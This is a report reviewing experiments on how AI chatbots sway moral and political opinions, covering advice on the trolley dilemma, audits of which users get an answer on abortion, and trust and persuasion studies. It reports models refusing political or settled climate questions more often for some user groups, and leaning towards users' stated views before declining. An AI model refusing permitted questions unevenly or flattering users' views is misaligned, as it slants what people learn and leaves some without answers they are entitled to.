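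Before answering, each participant read a short piece of advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. The advice either included several sentences of argument or gave only the recommendation. The researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". The table shows what share of the 1,269 participants then thought it was right to push the stranger.

| Advice | Told it is right | Told it is wrong | Gap (points) |
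|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, no reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral advisor, no reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 |

The advice had a very large effect, and adding reasons did not measurably increase it. With ChatGPT, the gap was 11 points wider without reasons, but this could be due to chance. A rough 95% range, calculated from the group sizes, runs from about 25 points wider without reasons to about 2 points wider with them, so the reasons are unlikely to have increased ChatGPT's influence by much.

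People found the advice more plausible when it came with reasons, but they didn't follow it more often. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a dilemma is unpleasant to think about, so people welcome any recommendation that gets them out of it and justify their choice afterwards. If that is right, an assistant that withholds its verdict leaves out the part of the advice that people were relying on.

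The experiment shows that reasons add little once people have a verdict. It doesn't test how much influence reasons have on their own, because every participant received a verdict. Suppose a verdict alone produced a gap of 50 points, reasons alone produced 45, and the two together also produced 50 because either one was enough to persuade most people who could be persuaded. The results would look much like those in the table, yet an assistant that dropped its verdict and kept its one-sided reasons would lose hardly any influence.

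Even when the argument was cut from ChatGPT's answer, everyone had already seen the main reason for pushing the stranger, because the question to ChatGPT mentioned sacrificing one person to save five others and the dilemma makes the same comparison. On an unfamiliar policy, people would have much less information if they saw only a recommendation, so reasons might matter more.

The experiment also had no control group, so the gaps don't measure how far each recommendation moved people. The researchers chose this dilemma because advice about it had been unusually influential in their earlier work.

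Withholding a verdict may not be enough to avoid influencing users' opinions. GPT-4o's default summaries of historical events gave no verdict, yet their readers' opinions still differed from those of people who had read Wikipedia. A balanced response is supposed to avoid both a verdict and a lopsided selection of facts, and Krügel and colleagues did not test one.

The researchers consider training chatbots to decline moral advice, and doubt that it would work well. By the time they wrote, ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley dilemma and no longer recommended either option. But many everyday decisions contain a moral problem that nobody labels as one. If someone asks for help wording a report that leaves out a colleague's contribution, for instance, the model could treat this as a writing task. A chatbot that recognised every such case would decline so often that it would be fairly useless.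 The researchers would rather teach people how chatbots work and help them form firmer moral views of their own.

### Who gets an answer about abortion

Models also differ in how often they decline political questions, and some decline more often with certain users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six models with scripted conversations. The abortion conversation had six versions. In five of them, the user first revealed a view over several messages, from strongly conservative in one version to strongly liberal in another. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. In the sixth version, the user revealed no view. Each model had 50 conversations per version and gave three answers in each, for a total of 900 answers per model.

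Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if the model gave no view of its own, even if it explained both sides at length. His refusals therefore include answers that would count as balanced in most of the experiments on opinion. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, classified the answers and scored those that took a position from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Both were also among the six models tested, but the main results were the same when either model was the only judge.

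| Model | Answers with no position | Average position when it took one, by user group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

Gemma, a Google model, took no position in any of its 900 answers. It first described both sides at length and, when pressed, replied that the question had no objective answer. Claude took a position in 48 of 139 answers to strongly conservative users (35%) but in only about 3% of its answers to everyone else. The total is 139 rather than 150 because Timoneda dropped answers on which the judges disagreed.

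The models can evidently take sides, since every one of them adapted its answer to the user's taste when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Their restraint on abortion must come from how developers train or instruct them, although the audit can't show whether a developer intended any particular pattern. The audit also queried the models directly rather than through the companies' apps, where extra instructions might change the responses.

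A model that declines to give an opinion when asked directly may already have sided with the user earlier in the conversation. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda scored models' replies to messages in which users described their own views, with 5 meaning no lean. Before DeepSeek declined to give an opinion, its replies to the last of these messages averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones. Even Gemma, which also declined, leaned towards strongly liberal users in its first three replies, reaching 7.0, before returning to the middle.

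### Why uneven declining is a slant

Suppose 100 strongly conservative and 100 strongly liberal users ask an assistant about abortion, and it gives its view to 35 of the conservatives and 3 of the liberals. Whatever that view is, the conservatives are much more exposed to its influence. The assistant mostly strengthens conservative views if it agrees with the users it answers, and mostly challenges those views if it disagrees. Even a moderate compromise would pull far more conservatives than liberals towards the middle.

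Users can't tell from their own conversations whether an assistant declines some political groups more than others, because each refusal looks neutral. An average can also hide the difference. If a researcher scores every refusal as 5, a model that declines almost everyone will appear centrist no matter whom it answers. Timoneda's comparison of two versions of Grok is an example. When users pressed a second time, Grok 3 answered liberals most often, including 68% of moderate liberals. Grok 4.3 answered more conservatives and stopped agreeing with liberals. With refusals scored as 5, the two versions averaged 5.10 and 4.72, so the change looks minor.

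An assistant can also decline more often with some users than with others, even on questions that evidence can settle. On climate change, Gemma took a position in 96% to 100% of its answers to most users, and that position matched the scientific consensus. It took a position in only 52% and 58% of its answers to the two groups of sceptical users, who had the most to learn from a clear answer.

A developer could check whether a model declines more often for users with certain views by giving it the same question from users with different views and comparing how often it declines. Fisher and colleagues' warning about refusing questions from only one side also applies here, but a test that varies only the questions would not show whether the model treats the same question differently depending on who asks it.

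### Opinions after a declined answer

None of the studies described here measured whether people's opinions changed after an assistant declined to answer. The studies of refusals measured satisfaction or whether people kept chatting. Krügel and colleagues gave every participant a verdict, and Timoneda used scripts instead of human users, so there were no opinions to measure.

A trial of a voting-advice chatbot came somewhat closer to testing an assistant that declines to take a side. Before the 2024 European Parliament election, Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025) had 331 people in Germany use a chatbot based on GPT-4o. It answered their questions, asked for their views on up to ten policy statements, and explained how those views matched the parties' positions. Their paper, *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, reports that the chatbot encouraged reflection "without necessarily altering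 opinions". But people who finished also got a ranking of the parties, which is a kind of verdict, and the trial had no control group.

A flat refusal would probably leave users' opinions about the same as a control group's at first, since the users have read nothing new about the issue. Later effects are harder to predict. Some users would drop the question, while others would take it to a search engine, a friend or a more opinionated chatbot. An experiment that ended with the refusal would not measure any influence from those sources.

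## Whether seeming unbiased makes an assistant more persuasive

The same slant might influence people more in an answer that looks balanced than in one that is openly one-sided. This could happen if the balanced format makes people trust the assistant and they accept more of what a trusted assistant says.

The ratings described earlier give some support to the first step. In Song, Yang and colleagues' experiment, for example, people trusted the balanced chatbot more than the opposing one. But the opposing one changed more positions, so greater trust doesn't always mean greater influence.

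### Messages that mention the other side

Communication researchers studied a similar question long before chatbots existed by comparing one-sided messages, which leave out opposing arguments, with two-sided messages, which include them. Two-sided messages are called "refutational" if they also contain rebuttals to those arguments and "nonrefutational" if they don't.

Daniel O'Keefe's *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises his 1999 meta-analysis of 107 such comparisons. The table shows his averages, with examples of each kind of message. A positive correlation (r) means the message was more persuasive than a one-sided one.

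| Message | Example | Average effect compared with one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | Cities should shift some police funding to social services, because social workers handle mental health calls better. | |
| Nonrefutational | The same, plus: Opponents worry about slower responses to violent crime. | r = −0.05 (65 studies) |
| Refutational | The same, plus: Opponents worry about slower responses to violent crime, but officers with fewer mental health calls would have more time for it. | r = 0.08 (42 studies) |

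These differences are small, roughly 0.10 and 0.16 standard deviations. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990), an experiment with 17 messages, also found that refutational messages were the most persuasive and nonrefutational ones the least. *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages* (Allen, 1991) pooled earlier studies and reached the same conclusion.

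However, averages are a poor guide to any particular message. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed the 107 comparisons, which had 20,111 participants. With both kinds of two-sided message combined, the average difference from one-sided messages was almost zero (r = −0.002), but they estimated that a new study of the same type could plausibly find anything from −0.28 to 0.27.

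Allen interprets his results as support for the "discounting hypothesis", the idea that audiences give a speaker's claims less weight if the speaker ignores the other side. The refutational messages fit this idea, but the nonrefutational ones don't, since they also acknowledged the other side but persuaded people less than one-sided messages did. O'Keefe explains that a speaker who repeats an objection without answering it gives the audience a reason to disagree. Any gain in trust from mentioning the objection was evidently too small to make up for that.

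A refutational message describes the other side's argument in order to rebut it and reaches a single conclusion, so it is not a balanced response. The conservative chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' experiment did something similar when it mentioned affordable housing and then said what supporters of multifamily zoning overlook. A reader might notice that both sides appear but miss that only one is rebutted.

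Even the nonrefutational messages argued for a position, so none of these studies tested a balanced response. O'Keefe also reports that messages were more persuasive when they stated their conclusion explicitly (r of about 0.10, across 17 studies). An assistant that slants its arguments but leaves out the conclusion would therefore probably be slightly less persuasive than one that states it, unless seeming neutral gained it more trust than the messages in those studies gained.

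### Telling people that ChatGPT is biased

The older studies changed the message itself. Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison tested the effect of trust more directly by keeping the persuader the same and changing what people believed about it. Their preregistered experiment, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, included 2,144 Americans.

Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 4, then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1. The researchers instructed the model to persuade them of the economists' view without making up evidence.

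Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens. The first was blank. The second said that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make their answers balanced. The third said that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's views, which could bias its answers. The fourth added to that message facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. Republicans, for instance, read that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, while Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

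| Screen before the conversation | Average change in agreement with the misconception | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | −1.20 | |
| Training data biased towards the other party | −0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus Altman's political links | −0.86 | 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%) |

The share of people who completely abandoned the misconception fell from 34.4% with the blank screen to 22.1% with the strongest message. The general statement about bias had no detectable effect. It may have been too vague, or its mention of efforts to produce balanced answers may have reassured people. Other warnings have worked without mentioning a party. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), a general warning that models can be prompted to persuade roughly halved belief change. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI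 Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent also reduced persuasion.

People who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued back more, although DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that they might write less or dismiss what the model wrote. This suggests that a model could gain influence by seeming neutral, because people who believe it is neutral may not bother to think of counterarguments.

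Because the researchers randomly assigned the screens, this is good evidence that a reputation for bias reduces persuasion. It doesn't show that a reputation for balance increases persuasion, because every message made ChatGPT seem less neutral. Most people who saw the blank screen had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. If people already treat an unfamiliar assistant as roughly neutral, a balanced format might add little trust.

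The messages also described a bias against the participant's own party. Participants may have resisted persuasion because they thought ChatGPT was biased, or because they thought it favored the other party. Adding a group that read about a bias towards their own party would help separate these explanations. That message should also reduce persuasion if only neutrality matters, but it might increase persuasion if people mainly trust their own side.

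The 28% may be too low, because there was no control group to show how far ratings would have fallen without the AI. If they would have fallen by 0.3 points in every group anyway, for example, the AI's effect would have been 0.56 points instead of 0.90, a reduction of 38%.

### An American and a Chinese label

In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 American adults debated a chatbot called either DiscoveryAI, supposedly from an American company, or ZhengheAI, supposedly from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's view. The topic was either whether national security requires some government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

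On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant full agreement with the chatbot's side, average opinion moved from 25 to 36. The label did not significantly affect this change (p = 0.30). It did affect one kind of trust before the conversation. People rated the Chinese model about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on "human-like" trust, which covers its good intentions and integrity, but rated its competence the same.

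The loss of trust therefore did not measurably reduce influence, but the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The strongest message in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment reduced persuasion by 0.22 standard deviations, and a study of 403 people would fail to detect a difference that size about 40% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also asked people after the conversation how objective the chatbot had been, and the label made no significant difference to their answers either. This may explain why the two experiments had different results. The messages about ChatGPT described a political bias in its answers, and more people then saw it as biased against their party. People can't tell from a Chinese company's name which side a chatbot will take on whether social media makes people stupid.

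People who rated the chatbot as more objective tended to end up closer to its position. The researchers analysed each of the four combinations of label and topic separately and found this association in all but one, the American chatbot on social media. But the strength of the association didn't differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.89), so there is little reason to think that objectivity mattered less in that one.

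The researchers had planned a mediation analysis to test whether the label changed perceived objectivity, and whether that in turn changed how far people's opinions moved. They dropped the test because the label had no effect on opinions, and reported the associations instead.

Even a successful mediation analysis would have left the second step uncertain. The researchers could randomly assign the label, but not how objective each person found the chatbot. There are at least three ways the association could arise:

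- People who thought the chatbot was objective accepted more of its arguments.
- People whom the chatbot persuaded then judged it to be objective, because they now agreed with it.
- Something else affected both. A participant who happened to get a well-argued reply might have rated the chatbot as objective and also changed their mind.

Only the first explanation would mean that seeming unbiased makes an assistant more persuasive. The second is quite plausible, since people gave their ratings after the conversation and, in several of the earlier experiments, were slow to notice a slant they agreed with. The third is possible too, because collective narcissism, a defensive belief in the greatness of one's own nation, was related both to how objective people found the chatbot and to how far their opinions moved, and the analysis of the four groups didn't adjust for it.

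Asking about objectivity before the conversation would rule out the second explanation but not the third. Randomly assigning what people are told about the assistant addresses both. DiGiuseppe and Robison make the same criticism of an earlier study, which measured people's beliefs about a model's neutrality without changing them.

### How much slant is left

The main reply to the worry about trust is that a response that really is balanced has little slant for trust to strengthen. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an answer's influence is its slant multiplied by how readily people accept it:

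Influence = slant × acceptance

In the ChatGPT experiment, the opinions of people who saw the blank screen shifted about 1.4 times as much as those of people who saw the strongest message (1.20 / 0.86). If a balanced appearance increased acceptance by the same factor, an answer with half the slant of a one-sided one would have about 70% of its influence (0.5 × 1.4). The balanced-looking answer would be more influential only if it kept more than about 72% of the slant (0.86 / 1.20). With no slant, its average influence would be zero, however much people trusted the assistant.

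This calculation is only an illustration. Nobody has shown that a balanced format increases acceptance by that much, and influence may not be proportional to slant. It also covers only the average change in opinion. People who trust a balanced response might take both sides' arguments more seriously, so more of them might change their minds in each direction.

It may also be hard to tell how much slant remains, since a paragraph for each side doesn't guarantee equally strong arguments. In O'Keefe's summary of earlier research, messages were slightly more persuasive when they named their sources (r of about 0.07) or spelled out their supporting arguments in full (about 0.14). If an assistant cited a city's published evaluation in the paragraph for shifting police funds, but wrote only that "some people worry about crime" in the other, reviewers who checked only that each side had a paragraph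 would miss the imbalance.

Trust may also carry over from one answer to the next. A user who has read ten balanced answers from an assistant might be less critical of an eleventh that leans one way. This is a reason to check the assistant's answers across many topics, including ones that don't look political.

Making people distrust assistants would also do harm, because trust can make accurate answers more influential as well as slanted ones. In the ChatGPT experiment, the model's arguments supported the consensus view among economists, and the messages about bias left more people with their misconceptions.

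### Separating appearance from substance

An experiment could test the argument by randomising an answer's content and its apparent neutrality separately. Among participants who read an answer, half would get a one-sided one and half a balanced one. Within each half, the researchers would tell some people that the assistant "gives both sides" and others that it "gives its own opinion". A control group would read no AI answer.

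The table shows one set of invented results that would support both the worry and the reply to it. The numbers are directional shifts on a rating scale.

| Content | Introduced as opinionated | Introduced as balanced |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Balanced | 0 | 0 |

In this example, seeming balanced makes a one-sided response 0.2 points more influential but does not change the influence of a balanced one. If the top two numbers were equal, the introduction would not have affected persuasion. If the bottom two were both 0.3, the supposedly balanced response would have had a slant that the researchers missed.

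To reduce that risk, a separate group of people from both sides could first rate the strength of each side's arguments without seeing any introduction. The researchers would also need to ask participants whether the assistant seemed balanced, preferably after the final opinion question so that asking didn't make them suspicious. Some participants would read a false description of the assistant, so the researchers would have to correct it afterwards. DiGiuseppe and Robison avoided this problem by using only true statements, which isn't possible when a one-sided response is described as balanced.

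The most realistic test would add a third kind of content, with a paragraph for each side but better evidence in one of them. It would also need the most participants. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, as in the ChatGPT experiment, needs roughly 320 people per group. If a mild slant halved the difference, the same chance would need about 1,300 per group.
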